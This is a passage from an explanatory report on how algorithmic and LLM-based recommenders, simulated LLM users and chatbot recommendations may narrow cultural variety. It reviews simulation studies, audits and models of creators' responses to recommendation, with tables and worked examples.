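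According to Salvador, the paper proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure. The comparison would need random assignment, because people who choose curated playlists may already be more adventurous. It would also have to last long enough for new tastes to form. Spotify has tried to predict from early signals whether someone will keep listening to a newly discovered podcast over two months. That is longer than a typical click-based measure covers but much shorter than the years Knight has in mind.

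Part of the theory could be tested sooner. A music service could stop recommending their most-played style to randomly chosen listeners for a month, then see whether they enjoy it more when it returns than listeners who had no break. If they don't, boredom is probably weaker than Knight assumes, and accurate recommendations would do less harm.

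## Simulations of recommenders built on language models

The simulations by Barlacchi, Chaney and their colleagues used conventional recommenders. Two studies simulate the feedback loop with LLM-based recommenders instead, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that what people see generally narrows less with generative recommenders than with conventional ones. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) concludes that LLMs can amplify popularity bias and gradually push users into separate groups.

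### Fifteen rounds of simulated shopping

Yang and colleagues built a simulation called RecLoop and tested four recommenders in it. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are conventional models that score every item against a shopper's history. TIGER and OneRec are generative models that produce semantic IDs. For OneRec, they used a public version of Kuaishou's design, built on an LLM with up to 3 billion parameters.

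The data are Amazon reviews from 4,905 people who bought office products and 19,412 who bought toys. An LLM called Qwen3-8B plays each person. It first writes a profile of the shopper, based on the real reviews, and the simulation then repeats three steps 15 times:

1. The recommender lists five items for each shopper.
2. The LLM reads the shopper's profile, recent choices and the five descriptions, and picks an item.
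3. The simulation adds the choice to the shopper's history and retrains the recommender.

Every five cycles, the LLM also updates the profile to reflect the shopper's latest choices. The real histories average about 11 items for office products and 9 for toys, so by the end most of the training data come from simulated choices.

The table shows how similar different shoppers' lists were in the last cycle, using the average Jaccard index, and how unevenly the recommendations were spread over the toys. Both measures describe what the shoppers saw, not what they chose.

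| Recommender | Similarity, office products | Similarity, toys | Gini for toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Two five-item lists that share one item have a Jaccard index of 1/9 (0.11), and two that share two items have an index of 2/8 (0.25). For office products, the generative models clearly gave shoppers more distinct lists.

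The toy results are less favourable. OneRec ended with the highest similarity of the four models, after a jump to 0.103 in the fourth cycle. Both generative models also ended with a higher Gini than either conventional model. Their Gini rose much less during the simulation, but only because they concentrated recommendations on a small part of the catalogue from the start.

Other research suggests why generative models might neglect obscure items even before any feedback. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026) traces the problem partly to beam search, which drops the codes of obscure items before generating a full ID, and partly to the probabilities that rank the finished list. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) attributes it to the usual methods of assigning IDs, which ignore popularity, so popular and obscure items compete at the same branching points.

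On toys, TIGER had both the lowest similarity between shoppers and the highest Gini. These results are compatible because, when all lists are the same length, the average number of shared items depends on squared shares, as the HHI does, so a few very widely shown items dominate it. For example, if a recommender fills lists of five evenly from only 100 toys, two lists share 5 × 5/100 = 0.25 items on average. If another recommender puts one best-seller on half of all lists and fills the remaining places evenly from 5,000 toys, two shoppers both see the best-seller a quarter of the time. Their lists therefore also share about 0.25 items, although this recommender uses 50 times as much of the catalogue. TIGER seems closer to the first case and Mamba4Rec to the second.

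In most cases, the range of categories on each shopper's list shrank, and the early decline was fastest under the conventional models. The reported exception is OneRec on the finer toy categories, where Yang and colleagues give an entropy of 1.49 to 1.57 times its starting value in all 15 cycles. That cannot be right for the first cycle, where the ratio must be 1. The numbers may be the entropy itself, since they fall just below the maximum for five items, which is ln 5, or about 1.61. If so, OneRec's lists were almost as varied as possible from the start and stayed that way.

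Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance could explain a difference as small as the one between 0.057 and 0.050. They also did not compare the recommenders' accuracy. Random recommendations would make shoppers' lists very different from one another, so low similarity is a good sign only if the recommendations are also accurate.

### Narrowing inside the codes

Generative recommenders can also narrow in a way that item counts do not detect. For office products, Yang and colleagues measured how the entropy of each code in the semantic IDs changed between the first and last cycles, from the broadest code to the most detailed.

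| Fall in entropy | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 53.6% | 40.4% | 13.4% |
| OneRec | 18.4% | 18.9% | 13.4% |

With TIGER, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of recommendations at the start and 86.6% at the end. Shoppers still saw different products, but most came from the same few groups. A film service with this problem might recommend hundreds of titles, nearly all of them thrillers or romantic comedies. The similarity score would stay low because two thrillers count as completely different items.

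The codes may not match categories people would recognise, so a loss of codes need not mean a loss of genres. A service could check by comparing its codes with genre labels, which is easier for films and music than for most products because films and music already have detailed labels.

*Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) finds that generative models exaggerate the popularity of common codes at each step, and more at the second code than at the first. This is compatible with the finding above, which concerns change over 15 cycles rather than bias at a single point in time. The second code could start out more biased and still change less.

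The loss of variety also depends on the information used to create the codes. Yang and colleagues compared codes based on product descriptions with codes based on which products the same people bought. On office products, TIGER used far fewer different code sequences by the end when its codes came from purchases, probably because purchase data place popular products close together, which gives the feedback loop a cluster to reinforce. OneRec was hardly affected, and on toys its finer codes lost less variety when they were based on purchases than on descriptions. Neither kind of code, then, always preserves more variety. YouTube's PLUM combines both kinds of information, and these results do not show which effect would dominate there.

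Larger models kept more of the codes in use. On toys, the 3-billion-parameter OneRec used 233 of the 256 possible third codes in the last cycle, while the half-billion-parameter version used 70. For first codes, the counts were 129 and 63. The difference was smaller on office products, and three model sizes are too few to show whether the benefit continues in much larger models.

### When an LLM writes the profiles or the data

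None of the systems in EchoTrace generates semantic IDs. Park and colleagues tested three other ways of using an LLM:

- LLMRec has GPT-4o write profiles of users and items, and a recommender trains on them.
- Cold-Item Aug gives GPT-4o a person's history and two items that nobody has tried, and asks which one the person would prefer. It adds the answer to the training data as if the person had really chosen that item.
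- A-LLMRec uses OPT-6.7b, a much older model from Meta, to make the recommendations itself.

The study sets out three hypotheses. The first is that profiles and data written by an LLM will contain biases and unsupported claims. The second is that an LLM that ranks or selects items will favour popular ones, give inconsistent answers and recommend items that do not exist. The third is that these problems will build up when the system retrains on its own output.

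The simulation starts from real records of films rated on MovieLens, books reviewed on Amazon and businesses reviewed on Yelp. It trains each system on the earlier records and divides the later ones into five periods. If a person really consumed K items in a period, the system recommends K items to that person. A mixing coefficient, α, then sets how many of the recommendations the simulation records as consumed:

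- Recommended items recorded = αK, rounded down
- Real items recorded = K minus that number

For example, if someone watched 11 films and α is 0.5, the simulation records 5 recommended films and 6 that the person really watched. If α is 1, all 11 recorded films are recommended ones. The system then retrains and the next period begins.

The simulation by Park and colleagues has no simulated users who accept or reject recommendations. Its main results use an α of 1, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test. This setting is even more extreme than full adoption in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, where people still chose from a list.

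For MovieLens users whose real details are known, GPT-4o's profiles gave the wrong occupation 93.16% of the time, the wrong age group 73.68% and the wrong gender 25.35%. A person's job is hard to guess from their favourite films, and GPT-4o labelled many users as film critics, an occupation that does not exist in the data. Repeating the same request changed the inferred age for 21% of users. These errors would affect diversity only if they changed what the system recommends, which the study does not measure separately.

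A-LLMRec recommended nonexistent items in 4.07% of cases for films, 7.40% for books and 13.14% for Yelp businesses. A real service could remove these by checking each recommendation against its catalogue.

The results on popularity are more relevant to culture. In all three datasets, LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug recommended items that were more popular than those people had actually consumed, while A-LLMRec's recommendations were about as popular as people's real choices or slightly less so. In the combined results, the gap in popularity between recommended and consumed items grew from the first period to the last. The errors in the profiles mostly persisted without getting much worse. For example, the share of MovieLens users whom GPT-4o labelled as men rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

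### Did users really split into two groups?

Park and colleagues looked for polarisation by dividing MovieLens users into two groups, based on the embeddings A-LLMRec had learned for them by the last period. When they traced the same users back to the first period, they found that the distance between the centres of the two groups had grown from 3.73 to 9.29. LightGCN, a conventional collaborative filter, showed much weaker separation or no consistent trend.

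Part of this growth may come from the method, because groups chosen by final position will usually look further apart at the end than at the beginning even if people's positions drift at random. Comparing the result with LightGCN, which went through the same procedure, helps somewhat, but distances in the two models are not on the same scale. If retraining doubled every number in A-LLMRec's user embeddings, the distance would double even if nobody's recommendations changed. Dividing the distance by the spread within each group would correct for this difference in scale.

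The two groups also had almost identical mixes of genres in their histories and received similar mixes of popular and obscure films. The separation therefore does not show that people were watching different kinds of film, the difference that would matter for cultural diversity.

Park and colleagues suggest instead that A-LLMRec was relying on its own earlier output. They looked at which film in each person's history received the most attention, a measure of how heavily the model weights each part of its input. For 86–92% of users, the system had recommended that film earlier. With an α of 0.5, the figure was 45–65%. But a model that simply weights recent films most heavily would produce much the same pattern, because all the recently added films are recommendations when α is 1, and about half are when α is 0.5.

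Comparing the two values of α gives clearer evidence about accuracy. With an α of 1, A-LLMRec's recall, the share of people's real later choices that it recommended, fell by up to 6.19% over the five periods. With an α of 0.5, it rose by 23.74%. Choices people make without the recommender seem to help it track their tastes, so a service may benefit from making it easy to search and browse.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

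| | RecLoop (Yang and colleagues) | EchoTrace (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of LLMs | Playing shoppers and, in OneRec, generating item codes | Writing profiles, adding data or recommending items |
| Who accepts recommendations | An LLM picks from five | The simulation records them as consumed |
| Main comparison | Two conventional recommenders | People's real choices |
| Main measures | Variety and overlap of lists, Gini, variety of codes | Popularity, errors and distance between groups |

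These differences explain most of the disagreement. RecLoop found that its generative models often did better than two conventional ones, while EchoTrace found that two of its systems favoured popular items more than people do. Both findings can be true because a recommender can be less biased than an older one and still more biased than its users.

In all the studies, recommendations tend to concentrate on popular items as the loop repeats. In RecLoop this also happened with the two conventional models, so the growing popularity gap in EchoTrace may be a general effect of retraining rather than of using LLMs. Running EchoTrace's popularity test on LightGCN as well would help settle this.

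The effect of adding an LLM depends on how it is used. Replacing a recommender with a large generative model may produce more varied lists, while using an LLM to fill gaps in the data may push people further towards hits. A fair comparison would put all these systems through the same feedback loop, with the same users and measures.

### Can an LLM stand in for a real person?

RecLoop's results also depend on whether Qwen3-8B behaves like a real shopper. Its instructions are to pick exactly one item, but they also allow it to decline if nothing appeals, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often it declined. The simulated shoppers cannot search, visit another shop or stop using the service, so nearly everything the recommender learns after the start comes from their responses to its own lists. This probably makes the feedback loop too strong.

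Fifteen choices could also represent anything from a few minutes of watching short videos to several years of buying office products.

The LLM's biases could also influence the results. If Qwen3-8B is slightly biased towards well-known brands, all 4,905 office shoppers share that bias, and the recommender learns it as if it were a common taste. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that LLM-simulated users accept too many recommendations and lean towards popular items.

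Yang and colleagues did not check their shoppers' choices against real behaviour, but Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs against real behaviour in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*. They gave 11 LLMs the histories of 200 real Kuaishou users and asked the models to predict what each person did next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, while people who attempted a sample of the task scored 56.11. Models released since then may do better.

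The kinds of error matter more for diversity than the overall score. The LLMs greatly overestimated how often users respond positively, for example with a like or a purchase. Real users did so less than 10% of the time. The simulated users were also too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues divided the variation in each person's own behaviour by the variation between people, and found a ratio of about 0.29 for real users and 0.7–0.87 for simulated ones. Simulated users therefore differed from one another only slightly more than each varied in their own behaviour. A simulation with such users could overstate homogenisation because they are too alike from the start.

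This problem affects all four recommenders in RecLoop, so the comparison between them may be more reliable than the individual figures. But it may not affect them equally. OneRec and the simulated shoppers both use LLMs that learned associations between products from text, so OneRec might suit simulated shoppers better than real ones.

Simulated users may also fail to get bored or fed up when they should. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, changed LLM users' profiles to make them more active. In one test with nine poor film recommendations for every good one, the more active users looked at 3.89 pages instead of 1.00, and their satisfaction score rose from 3.06 to 6.51. By contrast, real MovieLens users who rate more films tend to give lower ratings. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the LLM how well each page matched the person's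 usual tastes before it decided whether to continue.

Other errors could make simulations underestimate concentration. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared how LLMs and people choose songs, and its results suggest that a song's place in a popularity-ordered list affects people's choices much more than LLMs' choices. If so, real listeners would reinforce a recommender's top choices more strongly than simulated listeners do.

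Predicting individual actions is especially difficult. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested LLMs on 31,865 real online shopping sessions and found that they predicted only 11.86% of shoppers' actions correctly. A small model trained on real sessions reached 17.26%. A simulation can get some clicks wrong and still get the overall pattern right, but only if its errors don't all point in the same direction.

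*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of simulated users. The researchers trained an LLM to explain people's past choices and gave each simulated user a daily routine. They then simulated 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, and their simulator matched the real differences in page visits better than earlier simulators did. When they used it to choose a recommender's settings, real users visited 4.15 pages on average, up from 3.21. Simulated users can therefore help predict short-term engagement, but the study did not test whether they can predict changes in diversity.

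### Twenty simulated viewers of short videos

Short videos are closer to cultural goods than office products are. *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to play 20 viewers in a simulation with more than 4,000 videos from a Chinese platform. The LLM saw only the title, tags, category and creator's popularity for each video, and could choose to watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike it. The recommenders were conventional, so the study tests LLM viewers rather than LLM-driven recommendation.

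The main result depended on how the researchers described the viewers. When the LLM playing a viewer was given a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or escapism, the variety of what it watched fell sharply and then partly recovered. When it was given personality scores instead, variety fell and stayed low. The recommender was the same in both cases, so the wording of a viewer's profile can determine whether a simulation predicts a lasting loss of variety.

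The study also defines filter bubbles in relative terms, counting a viewer as in one if they see fewer categories than the median viewer. If everyone's range halved, the share of viewers in a filter bubble would stay the same. The entropy figures are more useful because they would show the drop in range.

Sukiennik and colleagues also found small differences between demographic groups, such as more varied viewing among older users. These differences may partly reflect the LLM's stereotypes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared LLMs' survey answers with those of real people and found that demographic traits predicted attitudes far more strongly in the LLMs' answers. This was also true of the larger models it tested.

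Some of the simulated behaviour is believable. One simulated viewer began with a general interest in history, watched a video about Soviet leaders, and then skipped another history video because it was about something else. But the study has no numerical comparison with real users, so it does not show that real viewers' interests narrow at the same rate.

RecLoop is even further from cultural consumption because it covers products such as staplers, which people rarely return to or tire of in the way they replay songs, follow series and tire of genres. EchoTrace includes films and books, but it has no users who could become bored with them.

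Companies could test simulated audiences on experiments they have already run. Spotify, for example, could give simulated listeners the two sets of podcast recommendations from its 2019 trial and see whether they respond as the real listeners did. An unpublished trial would be a better test, because the LLM's training data may include the published results. If the simulation reproduced several such results, including how they changed over time, companies would have more reason to trust its predictions about the next few years.

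## Asking a chatbot what to watch, read or hear

The recommenders in these simulations learn from records of what people bought or watched. People can instead ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to recommend a film. A general-purpose model can also reorder the list that a platform's recommender has already chosen.

### How many people do this

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Roughly one in four used them daily (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026). These figures cover every kind of use.

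Gracenote (2026), the part of Nielsen that sells data about films and programmes, provides more specific figures. Among its respondents aged 13 and 14, 49% called chatbots the best source of film and television recommendations, compared with 41% for streaming and cable menus, according to Screenvoice. Across all ages, 57% said chatbots already were, or could become, their preferred way to find out what to watch, but that includes people who have never tried it. The main survey covered more than 4,000 American users of the internet and chatbots, according to PPC Land's *Most TV viewers distrust AI search results, Gracenote study finds*, so its percentages may not hold for everyone. There appears to be no sound estimate of how much people watch, read or hear because a chatbot suggested it.

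### What the lists contain

In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 lists of what real people had liked and asked for 50 recommendations for each person. The lists came from Facebook (books), Last.fm (music) and MovieLens (films).

The researchers tried 30 prompts before choosing one. When they only listed what the person liked and asked for 50 recommendations, about 71% of the answers were too short or repeated items. Telling ChatGPT to act as a recommender system removed the duplicates. The audit used that prompt and analysed the first ten items on each list. The table compares ChatGPT-4 with RP3β, the most accurate collaborative filter on all three datasets. Popularity is the average number of people in the data who had consumed each recommended item.

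| | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the catalogue | 2,234 | 1,507 | 1,862 |
| Different items recommended, ChatGPT-4 | 1,004 | 944 | 553 |
| Different items recommended, RP3β | 1,888 | 831 | 744 |
| Gini, ChatGPT-4 | 0.895 | 0.798 | 0.915 |
| Gini, RP3β | 0.694 | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Popularity, ChatGPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| Popularity, RP3β | 44 | 153 | 100 |

ChatGPT-4 spread its recommendations more widely than the collaborative filter for music, but less widely for books and films. Its choices were less popular on average in all three cases, so the concentration on books and films does not come simply from repeating the biggest hits. ChatGPT-4 seems to repeat a different set of titles. If a recommender offered everyone the same ten moderately popular novels, their average popularity would be moderate, but the Gini coefficient would be close to 1 because the recommendations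 would be so concentrated.

The comparison leaves out very obscure works because the researchers removed every item with fewer than ten recorded users. ChatGPT may also have been trained on some of the data. Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of another MovieLens dataset. Both models are now several generations old.

When a request includes no personal history, chatbots' answers lean heavily towards the West. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, for the "Top 100" bands, singers, composers and other kinds of musician, and then for the country of each. The prompts were in English, Spanish and Chinese for ChatGPT, and in English and French for Mixtral. Western countries dominated, especially the United States, and the models almost never named anyone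 from Asia or Africa.

Changing the prompt's language made little difference. Spanish prompts produced slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts slightly more from China. Kruspe suggests that the language of the training text may matter more than the language of the prompt. About 46% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models, is in English. Russian, the next most common language, makes up 6%.

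A request for the top 100 invites famous names, and a panel of European critics might produce a similar list, but Kruspe did not collect human lists for comparison. For books, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4 and ChatGPT had more information about popular novels by white American authors than about novels by Black American authors or English-language novels from around the world. Neither Kruspe nor Di Palma and colleagues report when the recommended works came out, so their audits do not show whether chatbots favour particular periods.

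*Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested how much the recommendations of Google's Gemma models change when people include details about themselves. Sensitive personal attributes changed the recommendations of the 12-billion-parameter version more than those of the 4-billion-parameter version. Adding a relevant preference, such as a liking for action films, made the lists for different groups more similar. The researchers reasonably count this as a reduction in bias, but the same change would appear as homogenisation in a study of cultural diversity.

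When a chatbot searches a catalogue before it answers, the search tool and the catalogue also affect the result. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026) tested book-recommending agents and found that structured search concentrated exposure on the most popular matching books far more than keyword search did. The catalogue came from Wikidata and included only books with English titles. English appears on 83.2% of its records and the United States on 41.5%, so even an agent that picked at random would mostly recommend English-language books.

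### One model for millions of people

A collaborative filter distinguishes users by their histories, but a chatbot that has no information about its users can only go by their questions. People who type the same question therefore draw from the same set of probable answers.

Training can make those answers more typical. Developers tune chatbots on people's ratings of answers. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooling the ratings serves an "average user" who may not exist. To apply the argument to films, suppose 60% of raters prefer a famous film and 40% prefer an obscure one. A recommender with individual histories can give each group what it likes. A model tuned on the pooled ratings learns to favor the famous film and tends to offer it to both groups.

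Chatbots vary their answers. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a test in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts, including a request for recent science-fiction novels, through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. They almost never got the same list twice. But how often particular brands appeared varied less than the lists did, according to Communicate.

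A chatbot's lists can differ nearly every time and still draw on very few works. For example, there are 252 ways to choose five books from ten. If all are equally likely, two readers have only a 0.4% chance of getting the same five, but they will share 2.5 books on average, and all their recommendations will come from the same ten books.

### How similar rival models are

Competition between chatbots would limit homogenisation if each one recommended different works. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the main measurement of similarity across models. It put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per question from each, and compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity.

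Across pairs of the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity between answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text written by other models, but they could not check because companies keep the details secret.

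Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated questions are too low a baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that their answers express the same ideas.

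This criticism accounts for only part of the effect. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People might choose a river nearly as often, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus, but neither team has usable human answers.

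A study of 22 models and 102 people found that the models' ideas were individually more original than people's but more similar to one another, according to 刘 (2026) in *AI与人* (Science and Technology Daily, China). An unusual idea can seem original to each person who receives it, even if everyone receives the same one.

These studies mostly concern writing and ideas, and recommendations may behave differently. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the brands that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models recommend. The two companies' models often chose different brands but tended to leave out the same little-known ones. If this also applies to culture, a reader who switched chatbots would get a different well-known novel, but the chatbots would still tend to leave out obscure ones. Researchers could check by giving several chatbots the same viewing histories and comparing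 the films they recommend and the films they never mention.

### Asking for something obscure

Much of this evidence comes from people asking simple questions, but a user can ask for something as specific as a Senegalese comedy from the 1970s, say which ones they have already seen, and reject the first five answers. A chatbot may also need little information to be useful. ChatGPT-4 recommended books, music and films more accurately than RP3β for people with no more than ten recorded choices.

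General requests for variety have had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A chatbot may likewise recommend the same few cult films to everyone who asks for "something obscure".

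*Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) tested similar requests on MovieLens, counting the least popular 80% of films as niche. Asking for a "diverse" list slightly increased the number of niche films but made the recommendations much less accurate. Asking the model to avoid recommending only popular films also helped somewhat, but not enough for people who mainly watch niche ones. A more specific request might work better because it gives the model a criterion other than low popularity.

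Memory can make a chatbot more like a personal recommender. The system adds past conversations and stated preferences to the prompt, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Gârbacea favours such personalisation but accepts that it could create filter bubbles. Like Spotify's personalised podcast row, personalisation through memory might make users less alike while narrowing what each finds.

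### An LLM that reorders YouTube

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an LLM matches recommendations to a person's viewing history. The study used the YouTube viewing of American adults, which Nielsen recorded in 2021 and 2022. Nielsen did not record YouTube's recommendations, so an earlier team had replayed each person's viewing through an automated account and saved the 30 recommendations YouTube made after each video.

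The researchers divided these records into overlapping sessions of ten consecutive videos and kept 9,848 sessions with enough political content, from 97 people. They gave summaries of the watched and suggested videos to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, and asked each model to reorder the suggestions. In one prompt, they asked only for personalisation. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and told the model to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

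The table covers only people with right-leaning histories because there were too few left-leaning sessions for reliable results. Each percentage is the chance that a video of the stated kind ranks above one that is not. A random order would give 50%.

| | YouTube's order | Personalisation only | Added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video matches the person's main topics | 51% | 57–61% | 54–55% |
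| Video is conspiratorial or extreme | 48% | 50–62% | 24–43% |
| Range of political views in the top ten (entropy) | 1.51 | 0.17–0.26 lower | No significant difference from YouTube |

Whether the same model narrowed the list therefore depended on a few sentences in the prompt. But asking for variety only brought the political range back to YouTube's level, and it reduced the improvement in topic matching.

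The narrowing does not seem specific to LLMs. When Ghasemian and colleagues used no LLM and ranked videos by how close their embeddings were to the person's history, entropy still fell by 0.22. But an LLM such as Spotify's GLIDE can be redirected with a written instruction.

Instructions don't correct every bias. *Polarization by Default* audited how LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose posts for social media feeds, using 540,000 simulated selections. The selections amplified polarisation under every prompt, but the treatment of toxic posts depended strongly on the prompt's wording.

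Nobody watched videos from the reordered YouTube lists, so the experiment measures exposure rather than consumption. It is also about politics, but a similar test with film genres would be easy to run.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Even if a chatbot's suggestions are only slightly alike today, they could become more alike if later models learn from people influenced by earlier ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs from data, repeats them to users with added confidence, and then learns from the users again. The hypothesis is that diversity falls until one set of beliefs is so dominant that contrary evidence hardly shifts it.

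Qiu and colleagues express this as a model in which N − 1 people and one LLM try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes noisy observations and combines them with what they hear. The LLM gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the LLM's belief a weight of λ₂. The group ends up confident in a false answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.1, and each person starts with one unit of confidence. The LLM collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units from them, and each person takes back 20 × 0.1 = 2. Each person gets back twice their original confidence although nobody has learned anything new, because people treat the LLM as an independent source when it is partly repeating their own views. If λ₁ is only 0.05, each person takes back half a unit, so the feedback fades and people's own observations lead them to the right answer.

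Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, so even millions of users may not be enough to cross the threshold. The proof also assumes that people do not correct for the echo.

They then simulated the process with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", run on the same model, whose only information was the agents' beliefs. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language, but the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence.

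The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had on a free ChatGPT site over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general topics to specific ones. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. This measure covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

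On this measure, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. The clearer result is that the trend in diversity turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model, at all three switches with enough data. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between individuals. All six versions of that analysis estimated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

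A change in the trend at the date of an update suggests that the update mattered, but not that the feedback loop was responsible. If the new version is better at certain tasks, people may use it more for those and less for others. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. A stronger test would randomly assign people to either a chatbot trained on recent users' conversations or an otherwise identical one trained without them.

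None of this measures what people watched, read or heard. The mathematical model also applies only to questions with a true answer, and whether someone should prefer jazz doesn't have one. The double counting could still happen with culture. If many people watch a film because a chatbot praised it and then praise it online, the next model may treat their reviews as new evidence that the film is good.

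That loop is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot company usually does not know whether anyone watched the film. Netflix logs every play, while a chatbot company can learn only from what people tell the chatbot, how they rate its answers and what they write elsewhere, and most viewers never write a review. The effect would therefore probably build more slowly than on a streaming service, although it could favour the same works on every service at once.

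## What artists and studios make in response

The experiments and simulations described so far leave out how musicians, studios and writers change what they make in response to recommendation. Over several years, those changes could affect culture more than any shift in what people pick from a given catalogue.

### How recommendation could reach creators

A musician who can see which songs a service promotes has a reason to write similar ones. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) cites reports that artists have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. Recommendation can also affect who keeps working. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that systems tend to promote creators who already drive engagement, which makes it harder for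 new creators to get attention.

Studios can respond earlier, when they decide what to finance. Hadida, Lampel and colleagues (2020), in *Hollywood studio filmmaking in the age of Netflix*, describe streaming services as a challenge to how Hollywood has long chosen its films. A service can use viewing records to estimate a film's audience before anyone shoots it. These estimates could lead to imitations of past hits, but they could also justify a cheap, small-audience film that no cinema chain would consider.

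Small audiences matter more when a service can find them. Suppose a documentary about lighthouse keepers would appeal to one person in 2,000. A city of a million people has 500 potential viewers, too few to fill a cinema for long. A service with 300 million subscribers has 150,000, and a good recommender can reach many of them without advertising to everyone else.

### When creators imitate and when they specialise

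Jagadeesan and colleagues built a model to work out which of these pressures wins. Each user has a list of numbers, u, that describes their tastes, and each producer makes one work, described by a similar list, p. The direction of p is the work's genre and its length, ‖p‖, is its quality. The platform shows each user the work with the highest value of u · p. A producer's profit is:

Profit = number of users won − ‖p‖^β

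The exponent β sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality of a work doubles its cost if β is 1, and multiplies it by 16 if β is 4.

In a simple example, two equally large groups of readers have no tastes in common, with crime readers at (1, 0) and romance readers at (0, 1). A crime novel at (1, 0) costs 1 to write and is worth 1 to the first group and nothing to the second. A romantic thriller worth 1 to both groups has to be at (1, 1). Its length is √2, so it costs 2^(β/2) to write.

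| β | Cost of a crime novel and a romance novel | Cost of one romantic thriller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

When β is below 2, the thriller is the cheaper way to win both groups, and all the authors can settle on romantic thrillers. When β is above 2, excelling at both genres in one book costs too much, so different authors write different kinds of book. For any two equal groups, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the dividing line is:

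β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

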